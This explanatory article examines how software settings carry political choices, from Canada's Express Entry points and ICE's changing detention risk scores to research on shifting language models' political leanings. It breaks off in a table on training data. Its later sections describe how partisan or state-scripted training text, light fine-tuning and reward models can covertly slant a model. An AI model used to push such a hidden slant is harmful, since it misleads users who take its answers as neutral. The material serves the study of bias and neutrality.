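# Tuning AI systems toward political outcomes, and what it means for their neutrality

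## What does it mean to tune a system toward a political outcome?

Governments, courts and companies use software to score people, sort text and answer questions. Many American judges see a computed risk score before setting the terms of a defendant's pretrial release. Canada ranks would-be immigrants by points. Social media platforms run posts through classifiers, which sort them into categories such as "hate speech" and "not hate speech". Many people now ask chatbots about politics.

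All of these systems contain settings that somebody chose. Engineers call an adjustable value a parameter, though in machine learning the word usually means the numbers, often billions of them, that a model acquires in training. Tuning means changing any setting, whether a number, a written instruction or training text, so that the outputs change. Most tuning is not political. For example, a developer might make a spam filter less strict so that fewer emails are lost. Tuning becomes political when the output is something that parties, governments or movements fight over, such as how many migrants are detained, which groups receive grants, or how favorably a chatbot describes a candidate.

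### Where the choices sit in a scoring tool

The simplest tools follow written rules. They add up points, compare the total with a cut-off, and make a recommendation. Express Entry, Canada's system for selecting skilled immigrants, works roughly like this, and the federal immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), publishes the point values.

Someone first has to decide which facts the system counts. IRCC's *Comprehensive Ranking System (CRS) criteria* give a candidate points for a brother or sister living in Canada, but not for a cousin. These choices can change. According to IRCC's *Job offer* page, an offer of a senior management post earned 200 points and an offer in any other skilled occupation earned 50, until the department stopped counting job offers on 25 March 2025. Since 3 November 2026 they count again, for 50 to 100 points, but only in occupations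 with high wages.

The next choice is how many points each fact earns. A candidate without a partner gets 110 points for being 29 years old, 50 for being 40 and none for being 45. A provincial nomination earns 600, more than a perfect record on age, education, language and work combined. Under the November 2026 rules, a single candidate gets 110 points for one year of Canadian work in an occupation whose median wage is at least twice the national median, compared with 40 for a year of Canadian work in an ordinary occupation. Data on how immigrants fare could inform these numbers, but someone still had to choose earnings as the goal.

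A threshold is the score at which the output changes from one category or recommendation to another. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a classifier's threshold as "a value that a human chooses", not one that training produces. In its example the threshold is 0.8, so an item that scores 0.9 goes in the category and one that scores 0.7 does not. Lowering the threshold on a hate-speech classifier catches more hate speech but also removes more innocent posts. People have to judge which error is worse, and their judgement tends to follow their politics.

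Express Entry instead derives its threshold from the number of invitations. According to IRCC's *Express Entry* guidance, ministerial instructions set how many invitations go out in a round, and the department later publishes the lowest score that received one. Moosapeta (2025), in *Express Entry*, reported that a round of 1,000 invitations on 26 November 2025 for people with Canadian work experience had a cutoff of 531 points. Two days later, a round of 6,000 for French speakers had a cutoff of 408. Immigration News Canada connected that round to the aim of strengthening francophone immigration outside Quebec. A candidate with 450 points who qualified for both rounds would have been invited only in the second.

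A threshold alone can have a large effect on an outcome. In a hypothetical case, ten community groups apply to a provincial grant programme, and officials score each application out of 100.

| Group | Area | Score | Funded at 60? | Funded at 61? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Urban | 72 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Urban | 68 | Yes | Yes |
| C | Rural | 65 | Yes | Yes |
| D | Urban | 63 | Yes | Yes |
| E | Rural | 60 | Yes | No |
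| F | Rural | 60 | Yes | No |
| G | Rural | 60 | Yes | No |
| H | Urban | 57 | No | No |
| I | Urban | 54 | No | No |
| J | Rural | 49 | No | No |

With the threshold at 60, seven groups get money, four rural and three urban. Raising it to 61 removes three of the rural groups and none of the urban ones. The rule is the same for all ten applicants in both cases (fund every group whose score reaches the threshold), and no official consults the column that gives the area. An official who needed to save money and an official who wanted to punish rural voters would produce the same list of winners, so nobody can infer the motive from the list. Officials could also leave the threshold at 61 and bring E, F and G back by adding one point for groups in places without a public library, if that describes those three. Changing the points can have the same effect as changing the threshold, so anyone who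 inspects only one of them can miss the change.

The last setting in a scoring tool is the table that turns scores into recommendations. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), an American pretrial tool, uses nine factors to estimate how likely a person is to miss court, be arrested again, or be arrested again for violence, according to *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the initiative that supports the tool. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* asks each jurisdiction to draw up a grid, with the score for missing court along one side and the score for a new arrest along the other, and to write a level of supervision in every box. Local officials choose those levels, at first without knowing what success rate each score corresponds to in their own courts, because they can learn that only by using the tool for a while. They can also add exceptions.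 For example, a person with no record who is charged with first-degree violence will score very low, but many jurisdictions tell judges to consider stricter supervision anyway. The sample grid that the US Bureau of Justice Assistance reproduces from Mesa County, Colorado, sets risk against the seriousness of the charge instead. The same defendant, with the same scores, could therefore get different recommendations in two counties.

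It is easy to overlook the decision about how to respond to a risk score, because a high score already looks like a recommendation. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that a risk score predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes, but not what will happen if somebody does. APPR cites research in which court-date reminders raised appearance rates by about 30 to 50 percent, so a high score for missing court may be a reason to send a text message. A person has to make a further decision to treat it as a reason for anything harsher.

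### Where the choices sit in a language model

Chatbots run on language models, which learn to predict and produce text by training on a very large amount of it. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, a model's behaviour depends on weights, the strengths of the connections between simple processing units, and a training algorithm adjusts those weights whenever the model makes mistakes. Nobody sets the weights by hand, and the model has no points table that an outsider could read. People who want different answers therefore change what the model learns from or the software around the finished model.

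Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Developers choose what to include in that collection and what to filter out, and they may be considering only quality, copyright or duplication. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) write in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that biased training data is often an accident and sometimes a deliberate attempt to shape the output.

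Post-training covers the later rounds of training, in which developers train the model further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or reward it for answers that human raters prefer. This stage strongly influences how long and how polite the model's answers are, and how readily it gives an opinion. If most of the raters hold similar political views, their ratings can shift the model toward those views even if no one asked for that.

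The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The model's developer can write one, and so can a company that builds its own service on the model. A typical instruction is to avoid giving opinions on political questions, though Fisher and colleagues note that such prompts often fail on subtler cases, where the bias is implicit or the language is coded.

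Many chatbots also fetch sources when they answer, from the web or from a database of recent facts. Somebody decides which sites or records the system can reach and which come up first. These choices don't change the model's weights, but an answer about last week's election will rely on what the search returns.

Output filters come last. A filter is a separate program that checks the question or the draft answer and blocks what it flags, using a fixed list of terms or a classifier. A classifier again needs a threshold, and Fisher and colleagues find that existing moderation tools are poorly suited to scoring political bias or to deciding where refusal should begin. A filter can also tilt a system politically without changing the wording of any answer. If it blocks critical questions about one party and allows the same questions about another, each refusal looks harmless on its own, but together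 they favour the first party.

These settings differ greatly in cost. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and pretraining alone takes weeks or months. A system prompt is a page of text that one employee can edit in an afternoon. Different companies may also control these settings, as when one trains the model and another writes the instructions for a customer service bot that uses it. A user who gets a slanted answer cannot tell from the answer which company is responsible. Neither may be, because a language model's output is partly random. Fisher and colleagues observe that a model that is balanced on average can still be one-sided on a given occasion.

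### Accident, open policy and disguised policy

People who complain that a system is "politically biased" may have quite different things in mind, and the remedies differ as well.

A system may consistently favour one political side without anyone intending it, for example because its raters had similar views or its training text included more of one country's newspapers than another's. Nobody is to blame at first, but the leaning is hard to call accidental once the system's owner has learned of it and decided to leave it.

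Express Entry is the clearest case of a policy written openly into software. The November 2026 changes take a side on whether a country should prefer immigrants in well-paid occupations, which is contested. The immigration minister announced them in IRCC's *Canada refocusing Express Entry on top talent that drives economic growth* (2026) and said they were meant to better fit the country's economic and labour market needs. The department then recalculated the score of everyone already in the pool. Anyone can look up which version of the rules applied to a given round in IRCC's *Ministerial instructions respecting invitations to apply for permanent residence*, though the department publishes the instructions for a round only when it holds the round. Canadians who dislike the weight on wages can still see what to object to and which minister is responsible.

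A policy is much harder to deal with when it is built into software and the owner presents the output as a measurement. The tool is labelled "risk", "quality" or "harm", so its number looks like a finding about the person. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, argue that this happened with the US immigration detention tool, where officials changed scores and thresholds. A detainee who objects to a "moderate risk" rating seems to be arguing with a fact rather than a policy, unlike an immigrant who objects to losing points for age.

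The line between open policy and disguised policy is not always clear, because even an honest measurement requires some choices before anyone can use it. For example, designers of risk tools commonly divide a continuous probability into low, medium and high. *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on criminal justice risk tools, reports little evidence that these bands help people make better decisions, and warns that they can mislead. Where only 4.9 percent of people fail to appear in court, someone in the "high" band may still be very likely to appear. The designers may not have meant to deceive anyone, so the sensible test is whether the owner discloses the choice, and whether the people who rely on the output could find out that it was made.

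### Three senses of neutrality

People usually demand that such systems be neutral. Philosophers have argued for decades about what neutrality means, mostly in relation to the state, and Gaus, in *Liberal Neutrality*, complains of "considerable confusion" about what the word refers to. Some writers mean a limit on the reasons a government may give for acting, others mean that the effects of its policy should favour nobody, and there are many other versions. Three senses are enough to discuss decision tools and chatbots.

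A system is procedurally neutral if it applies the same rule to everyone. The invented grant programme meets this standard whether it is set at 60 or 61. The standard covers how the system applies its settings, not why someone picked them, so an official who picked them out of a grudge against rural voters can still fully meet it.

Neutrality of stance means that the output favours no side. This is close to Fisher and colleagues' definition, not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and it is what most people want from a chatbot when they ask about abortion or taxes. A chatbot can be neutral in procedure without being neutral in stance. For example, if it answers every political question by summarising the country's three most-read newspapers, it applies the same rule each time, but its answers will favour the government if all three papers do.

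Neutrality of effect means that no side ends up better off as a result, and checking it requires a baseline. In the grant example, a threshold of 57 would fund four urban groups and four rural ones, which is neutral if the standard is equal numbers of grants. If the standard is that nobody should lose what they had when the threshold was 60, 57 passes and 61 fails. If the standard is money in proportion to population, the table doesn't have enough information to tell. Fisher and colleagues hold that complete political neutrality is impossible. Even so, a system can fall short in one of these senses while meeting another, so calling a tool neutral means little without specifying the sense.

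## How did changed scores and cut-offs turn a detention tool into enforcement policy?

When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone the government wants to deport, it has to decide whether to detain them during their case. Since 2012, its officers have used software called the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) to help them decide. ICE first tried it in its Baltimore and Washington offices, and by the end of January 2013 was using it nationwide, for some 350,000 to 450,000 people a year. Koulish and Evans (2022) write in *Risk Classification Assessment in Immigration Detention* that the government meant the tool to reduce detention by limiting it to people likely to flee or endanger others.

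ICE kept the scoring rules secret. When Evans, Koulish and several colleagues requested them in 2014 under the Freedom of Information Act, ICE's parent department, Homeland Security, replied that it had no such records. After a lawsuit and a settlement, the department handed over more than 1,700 pages, including the scores and thresholds of each version up to 2016. Outsiders rarely get such a complete record of a government changing the settings of a scoring tool.

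### How the tool reached a recommendation

First, an officer records any special vulnerability, such as pregnancy or serious illness, and the RCA software looks for grounds on which Congress has made detention mandatory, such as certain convictions. For most other people, the recommendation depends on two scores.

The public-safety score adds up points for criminal history. In the first version, the charge that brought someone to ICE's attention added 2 points if ICE classed the offence's severity as low, 4 if moderate, 6 if high and 7 if highest. The most serious remaining conviction added points on the same scale, but fewer as it aged. A low-severity conviction, for example, added 2 points for five years and none after ten. Other convictions, open warrants for violent crimes, past escapes and suspected gang membership added further points. A total of 0 to 4 meant low risk, 5 to 11 medium,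 and 12 or more high.

Under a special rule, a charge of drunk driving or domestic violence earned 7 points, as many as intentional homicide, although ICE's own list put both offences in the low-severity class. But when the tool chose a security level for someone already in detention, it used the ordinary severity score instead. Evans and Koulish conclude that the designers knew the 7 points exaggerated the danger. That conclusion may be too quick, because drunk driving endangers people on the road, not in detention.

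The flight-risk score adds points for signs that a person might abscond and subtracts them for ties to the community. At first, a final deportation order with no appeal pending added 5 points, and no stable address added 2. A US-citizen spouse or child subtracted 2, and living with close family subtracted 1. A total of −5 or lower meant low risk, −4 to 1 meant medium, and 2 or more meant high. Few people could be rated low risk, because that required several ties at once.

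A grid then turned each pair of risk levels into a recommendation. ICE changed the grid twice in the period that the records cover.

| Public-safety risk | Flight risk | First version (to January 2014) | Second version (from January 2014) | Third version (from February 2015) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Release | Release | Release |
| Low | Medium | Supervisor decides | Release | Supervisor decides |
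| Low | High | Detain, bond possible | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Low | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides |
| Medium | Medium | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain |
| Medium | High | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible | Detain |
| High | Low | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible | Detain |
| High | Medium | Detain, bond possible | Detain | Detain |
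| High | High | Detain, bond possible | Detain | Detain |

"Bond possible" means the person can leave after paying at least $1,500. "Detain" means no bond, though most people in this group can ask an immigration judge for release, often after waiting for weeks. An ICE supervisor makes the final decision in every case and must give a written reason for overriding a recommendation. No reason is required when the grid makes no recommendation and leaves the decision to the supervisor.

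### What ICE changed in 2014 and 2015

Supervisors disagreed with the tool from the start, overriding a quarter of its recommendations in early 2013. The RCA recommended detention without bond for 47 percent of people, and supervisors imposed it on 76 percent. Drunk driving was one of the main causes of these disagreements. Some field offices detained everyone charged with it, while others set a standard bond of $25,000.

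ICE responded in January 2014 by cutting the tool's low public-safety band from 0–4 points to 0–3 and starting the high band at 9 points instead of 12. It also raised the severity ratings of most drug possession offences and lowered those of burglary, petty theft and illegal re-entry. In the flight-risk score, it gave family and property more weight, so living with close relatives now took off 3 points instead of 1. The new version was therefore harder on many people with a criminal record and easier on people with strong local ties and no record.

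ICE headquarters told its field offices in a memo that the changes would "strengthen alignment both with ICE priorities and with the actual Detain/Release decisions", which would mean fewer overrides. Evans and Koulish found nothing in the records to suggest that people with low scores had gone on to commit crimes. They asked for the data behind the choice of factors and weights but received none. Officers' habits differed from office to office, and a decision to detain someone is not evidence of what that person would have done if free. In ICE's defence, experienced officers may notice things that a points table misses.

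In February 2015, ICE went further by rewriting the flight-risk score to match the deportation priorities President Obama had announced in 2014, which placed recent arrivals high on the list. Entering without authorisation after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points, and 9 points meant high risk. Community ties could take off at most 6, so nobody who received those 14 points could be rated "low". ICE also stopped counting several factors that bear directly on flight risk, such as having absconded before or broken the terms of a bond.

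Recent arrivals may well have weaker ties on average, but the score already counted ties. The cut-off was a fixed date, so someone who had crossed the border in February 2014 still received the 14 points in the autumn of 2016. It is hard to see how a score that leaves out whether a person has fled before could measure flight risk. ICE's guide to the revision listed the administration's priorities alongside the recommendation the tool would typically give each group.

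The 2015 revision also lowered some scores and raised others. ICE moved ordinary traffic offences, such as driving without a licence, into a new "lowest" class worth 0 points. Unauthorised immigrants cannot get a licence in many states, so this removed a common reason for a higher score. ICE raised drug distribution and weapons offences to 7 points. Suspected gang membership, which ICE had lowered from 7 points to 5 in 2014, rose to 9, enough on its own for a high public-safety rating. The tool also stopped recommending bond for anyone.

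An invented case shows how these changes combine. Police stop a man for driving without a licence. He has one conviction for the same offence, from two years earlier. He entered the country without authorisation in March 2014. He has lived for more than six months in a mobile home he owns, with his wife and his daughter, who is a US citizen. Nothing else in his file affects the scores. The three versions applied in different years, but each can score the same file.

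| Item | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present traffic charge | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Earlier traffic conviction | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Public-safety total** | **4 (low)** | **4 (medium)** | **0 (low)** |
| Entry after 1 January 2014 | not counted | not counted | 14 |
| Lives with close family | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Six months or more at the address | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Child with US citizenship | −2 | −3 | −1 |
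| Owns property | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| **Flight-risk total** | **−5 (low)** | **−12 (low)** | **10 (high)** |
| **Recommendation** | **Release** | **Supervisor decides** | **Supervisor decides** |

The second version no longer recommends releasing him, only because 4 points now count as medium. The third no longer scores his driving but does score his date of entry. If he had crossed in December 2013, his flight-risk total would be −4 and the tool would recommend release. If an officer also suspected him of belonging to a gang, the first version would leave the decision to a supervisor, the second would recommend detention with bond possible, and the third would recommend detention without bond.

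### The removal of "release" in 2017

Both of those revisions came under a Democratic president, and the next major one came under a Republican, Donald Trump. On 5 June 2017, a few months after he took office, ICE removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations. From then on the tool could recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor, and ICE also changed it to refer cases two-thirds less often. Hausman (2025) found in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* that the tool then recommended detention in more than nine of ten cases. In the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, lawyers who later sued ICE alleged that the tool had also begun to rate long-standing residents as high risks.

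Hausman measured the effect using regression discontinuity in time, which compares outcomes just before and just after a sudden change. The people ICE arrested in the days before 5 June should have been much like those it arrested in the days after, so the new software is the most likely cause of an abrupt drop in releases at that date. Releases, with or without bond, fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent.

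The method assumes that nothing else relevant changed at the same time, such as officers being told to be stricter. Hausman also could not separate the effect of the new recommendations from the effect of changes to the flight-risk scores. The data did not include nationality or race, so the study could not compare effects across groups. Still, a drop of this size at a known date is much better evidence than a comparison of two presidencies.

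Hausman's figures on overrides help explain the drop. Before the change, officers rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release but almost none of its recommendations to detain. Afterward, they rejected "detain" only slightly more often, although the tool was recommending it for far more people. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse officers' decisions to release. In one study Hausman cites, judges in American criminal courts did the opposite, overriding 12 percent of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain. Hausman suggests that ICE officers lack a judge's independence because they answer to superiors. These officers were deciding real cases, unlike the participants in controlled experiments on deference to biased assistants.

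The cut in referrals may have mattered as much as the loss of the "release" recommendation, because a referral left the decision open, while a recommendation to detain nearly always settled it. Hausman concludes that "the software change accomplished a policy change".

### May a government make policy this way?

ICE has a serious case. Voters choose between parties that disagree about how many migrants to detain, and the winner is entitled to act on its promises. Under the statute, the government "may" detain or "may" release people outside the mandatory categories. The Supreme Court has accepted that an agency required to judge cases individually can still use reasonable presumptions and general rules. ICE also needs some way to make officers in 24 field offices follow the same policy, and software may do that better than memos. The link to policy was not entirely hidden either, since Obama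 had announced the 2014 priorities publicly and ICE had told its officers as early as 2012 that the RCA supported its enforcement priorities.

Immigration detention is civil, so the government may not use it as punishment, and the Supreme Court has justified it by the need to prevent flight and danger. Evans and Koulish therefore argue, in an analysis they call preliminary, that detaining people because of an entry date, under the label "flight risk", is unconstitutional.

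The other objection is to the secrecy. American law lets an agency change its policy only if it explains why. Detainees, their lawyers and the immigration judges who reviewed ICE's decisions did not see the risk levels. Supervisors saw a summary that might read "high flight risk", but they had to open the details to see the entry date that had produced it. Secrecy also hid plain mistakes. Evans and Koulish found that ICE had programmed the tool to treat the violation of a protection order as grounds for mandatory detention, although Congress had not made it one. They think the error may have affected thousands of people.

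Publishing the points would have resolved the complaint about secrecy, but ICE would still have needed a reason related to flight risk for assigning 14 points based on a date. Every version was neutral in procedure, but that does not help ICE, because the 2015 version still carried out one administration's deportation priorities.

### The New York lawsuit

In February 2020 the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) and The Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, sued ICE on behalf of people its New York office had arrested. They alleged that the office had followed an unannounced "no-release policy" since about mid-2017. ICE answered that no such policy existed and that its officers considered each person individually. Judge Hellerstein observed in *Velesaca v. Wolf* that ICE did not argue that a no-release policy would have been lawful, so the dispute was mostly about whether one existed.

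The plaintiffs relied on ICE's own data. From January 2013 to 5 June 2017, the office released about 16 percent of people outright and set a bond for another 13 percent. From then until September 2019, it released under 2 percent and set almost no bonds. Among people whom the RCA rated low on both flight and danger, the share released or granted bond fell from about 47 percent to about 4 percent. Hausman, then a doctoral student, did this analysis for the plaintiffs, so the court case and the 2025 study are not fully independent.

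ICE pointed out that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved a conviction or a pending charge, and that more people across the country were missing their hearings after release. Hellerstein replied that neither fact could explain a sudden change, because ICE had not shown that the people it arrested were very different before 2017. Arrests of people with no criminal background had gone up. On 31 March 2020 he ordered the office not to apply any practice stricter than those it had used before 6 June 2017. In this preliminary ruling, he found that the plaintiffs would probably prove that the policy existed. He did not rule that the RCA itself was illegal.

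The software probably does not explain all of the change in New York. Offices across the country used the same tool, yet the release rate fell by about half nationally and by more than nine-tenths in New York. The comparison is rough, because New York's earlier figure averages more than four years, including the time when the tool could still recommend bond. But it fits the plaintiffs' claim that the New York office had added its own policy. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a study of the New York records, also puts much of the responsibility on the officers, who detained the low-risk people the tool was supposed to keep out of detention.

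The parties settled in March 2022. According to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022), ICE agreed to consider release in every case, document each assessment, train its officers and send the plaintiffs' lawyers regular reports. ICE admitted nothing, and Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022) reports that it maintained it had never had a no-release policy.

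The settlement seems to have changed little. Between March 2022 and February 2025, only 0.8 percent of the cases ended in release and 0.4 percent in a bond, according to figures City Limits reported from an order that Hellerstein issued on 7 August 2025. The practice had continued after a court order, a signed agreement and a change of administration. Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president for almost all of that period. Hellerstein told ICE to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs. According to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, court monitoring will last an extra day for every day that ICE fails to comply.

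### The tool since then

ICE was still using the RCA in 2023, though unevenly. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* summarises a June 2024 report by the Department of Homeland Security's Inspector General, which found that ICE had skipped the assessment for 33 percent of the people it detained and that nine of its 25 field offices had completed less than three-quarters of those required. Khanal's *Detained by Design* (2026), in the American Immigration Lawyers Association's law journal, puts the share skipped in the 2022 fiscal year at 43 percent.

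The Inspector General worried that ICE might be releasing dangerous people. Over the two fiscal years, ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the RCA had recommended for detention, or about 3 percent. The RCA had rated 328 of those released a high risk to public safety. TheBlaze's *ICE released over 11,000 'high flight risk' illegal aliens* reported the total as a scandal. The label "high flight risk" does not show how many of the others received it because of their date of entry, so readers may have mistaken an enforcement priority for a finding about behaviour.

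ICE also has a newer tool, the Hurricane Score, for people it supervises outside detention. Khanal describes it as a machine-learning system that learns from past cases and rates how likely someone is to abscond, on a scale from one to five. ICE does not disclose what information the system uses or how much each item counts. Even a successful request like the one Evans and Koulish made might not produce anything as easy to read as the RCA's table of scores.

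In 2025 the government found a more direct way to increase detention. Forum Together's *Reclassifying ‘Applicants for Admission’* (2026) explains that immigration law had long treated people at the border differently from people whom ICE arrested inside the country. The second group could generally ask a judge for bond. In a memo of 8 July 2025, ICE moved many of them, including people who had lived in the United States for years, into the category that gets no bond hearing. For anyone in that category, a risk score can no longer lead to release on bond.

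Appeals courts have disagreed about whether the statute allows this. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, sided with the government, although *Trump's Radical Mandatory Immigration Detention Policy* (2026) points out that detainees there can still bring constitutional claims. *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's mandatory ICE detention policy* (Montoya-Galvez, 2026) reports that the Second Circuit, which covers New York, rejected the policy on 28 April 2026. Opponents of the memo had a text to challenge and won the Second Circuit ruling within ten months, whereas after the software change of June 2017 it took almost three years to get a court to find that New York probably had a no-release policy at all.

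## How does a language model get a political leaning, and how much does it take to change it?

ICE changed its detention tool by editing a table of points. A language model has no such table, so people who want to change its politics have to change the text it learns from, the examples that shape its answers, the numbers it computes while running, or the prompts it receives. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly on small models whose weights anyone can download. They usually measured the result with a political questionnaire, which makes studies easier to compare. But people rarely use chatbots to fill in questionnaires, so it matters whether a shift also appears in other tasks.

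### Further training on partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text of similar size: left-wing, centrist and right-wing news, and posts from left-wing, right-wing and non-political Reddit forums. They first filtered out hateful posts to see how ordinary political writing affects a model.

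The researchers scored each model on the political compass test, whose 62 statements place a person on an economic scale and a social scale. Both run from −10 (left or liberal) to 10 (right or conservative). RoBERTa can only fill in missing words, so they had it complete the sentence "I ... with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose".

Left-wing text generally moved the models left, and right-wing text moved them right. In the biggest shift, posts from left-wing Reddit forums took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, the Reddit collections changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and the news collections changed it by 0.64. Training on more partisan text, or repeating it more times, did not move the scores to the ends of the scale. Feng and colleagues suspect this is because the original pretraining,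 which was longer and used more text, is hard to override.

The researchers then trained the left-wing and right-wing versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labelled examples for each. Overall scores for hate speech barely differed, but the versions did better on hate speech against different groups. The version trained on left-wing news scored 89.9 out of 100 on hate speech against Black people, while the version trained on right-wing Reddit posts scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the left-wing version scored 86.2 and the right-wing version 86.9. These gaps are small, but they would affect many people on a platform that checks millions of posts a day.

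When detecting misinformation, the left-wing versions were stricter about false claims from right-wing outlets and more lenient about those from left-wing ones. The right-wing versions did the opposite. Partisan training could also make the detector worse overall. The right-wing Reddit version scored 86.0, compared with 88.8 for the original RoBERTa. An ensemble that combined the partisan versions' predictions scored 90.9, higher than any of them alone.

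### State media in the training data

Feng and colleagues chose their partisan text, but developers can also take in political text unintentionally, because they collect training data from the open web, where governments publish a great deal for free.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. They compared its Chinese-language documents with newspaper articles that the Chinese government had scripted and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. About 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with those articles. That is about 41 times as many documents as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged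 from 3 to 24 percent.

Commercial models had evidently trained on state media too. The researchers gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first half of distinctive 20-word phrases from it, and the models completed 3 to 10 percent of them, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from the web.

Counting only pages from state outlets' own websites underestimates how much of this text there is. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted such pages in FineWeb, another public collection, and found that they made up only 0.2 percent of the Chinese text. This is compatible with Waight and colleagues' figure of 1.64 percent, because only 12 percent of their matches came from a known government or news site, and 12 percent of 1.64 is about 0.2. The close agreement is partly luck, since the collections and the lists of sources differ. A developer who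 blocked the official sites would probably still take in most of the official text from sites that had copied it.

Small languages are more exposed to state media. Li and colleagues found that state outlets supply 17.8 percent of the web text in Uyghur and 7.8 percent in Belarusian. In both languages, somewhat more than half of that state text comes from government-controlled outlets, and the rest comes from editorially independent ones.

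State media made up 0.19 percent of English web text in 2025. State-controlled outlets supplied 39 percent of English state-media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025, a change no developer decided on. The most recent jump happened mainly because independent public broadcasters, wanting to protect their work, blocked the programs that collect web text. These figures apply the 2025 classification to every year. That classification had just moved the American agency behind Voice of America into the controlled group. Under the 2022 classification, the share rose from 33 to 82 percent.

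To test whether the text in the data changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model with little Chinese in its training data, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents. The sets were scripted news, other state-controlled news with the same topics and dates, and a random sample of other Chinese web text. Every version then went through the same standard post-training in English.

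When asked about China in Chinese, the model trained on only 6,400 scripted articles answered more favourably to the Chinese government than the original model did almost 80 percent of the time. After training on 64,000, when asked "Is China an autocracy?", it said that China is a democratic country. The version trained on 64,000 random web documents still called China an autocratic state.

The 80 percent figure measures how often answers became more favourable, not by how much. All three sets of documents pushed answers in the same direction, so part of the effect comes from Chinese-language text in general. But scripted news had the strongest effect, stronger even than other state-controlled news about the same events. The shift also appeared in answers to questions in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, whose writing overlaps with Chinese. Waight and colleagues caution that adding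 documents to a finished model only approximates how companies train theirs.

Outsiders can't run that experiment on a commercial model, but they can ask it the same question in two languages. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions asked in Chinese and in English. The answers were all translated into one language and didn't show which language the question had been asked in. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China's government in 75.3 percent of pairs, and in about half of pairs when the questions had nothing to do with China.

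The researchers also looked at 37 countries that are each home to most of the world's speakers of their main language. In countries with less press freedom, models gave answers more favourable to the government when asked in the local language than when asked in English. The results held when the team repeated the tests on the newest models. This pattern is only a correlation, and patriotic writing by ordinary people could produce some of it. Together with the experiment, though, it makes a good case that governments already influence models they neither own nor regulate.

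### Fine-tuning and rewards

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training uses far less data to turn the base model into a chatbot, so changing a political leaning takes many fewer resources at this stage.

In 2024, David Rozado gave political tests to 24 chatbots and found that most leaned left of centre. He then used a modest amount of fine-tuning to make left-wing, right-wing and moderate versions. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, describe the result as showing that light fine-tuning can move a model to any position on the political spectrum. PoliTune, a 2024 project by Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, gave models a chosen ideology by fine-tuning only a small share of their weights. Li and colleagues cite a third 2024 study, by Chen and others, in which a few slanted example answers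 shifted a model's positions and the effect spread to other topics.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) reviews several other attempts that made a model only slightly less left-leaning. It also mentions evidence that changing a model's leaning in one language changes it in others. A developer who fine-tunes a model on English examples may therefore also change its answers to people in countries the developer never considered.

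When developers reward a chatbot for answers that raters prefer, they often train a separate reward model to predict those preferences. If the reward model gives even slightly higher scores to answers that favour one political side, that bias could spread to a very wide range of the chatbot's answers.

There is little evidence on this question. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (a 2026 paper) cites a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues, which found that optimising for truthfulness made larger models lean further left, although nobody had asked for a political change. The truthfulness data may have had a slant that its makers overlooked, or the statements that count as true in such data may agree more often with left-wing positions. The difference matters because, in the second case, removing the leaning might also make the model less accurate.

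### Which stage causes the usual leaning?

Most tests of chatbots find a left-wing leaning, at least on social questions, though people disagree about how large it is.

The training data lean the same way. Ceron and colleagues sampled the English text used to train three open models and had two other language models classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The great majority were neutral, mostly because they had nothing to do with politics.

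| Training data | Model and stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
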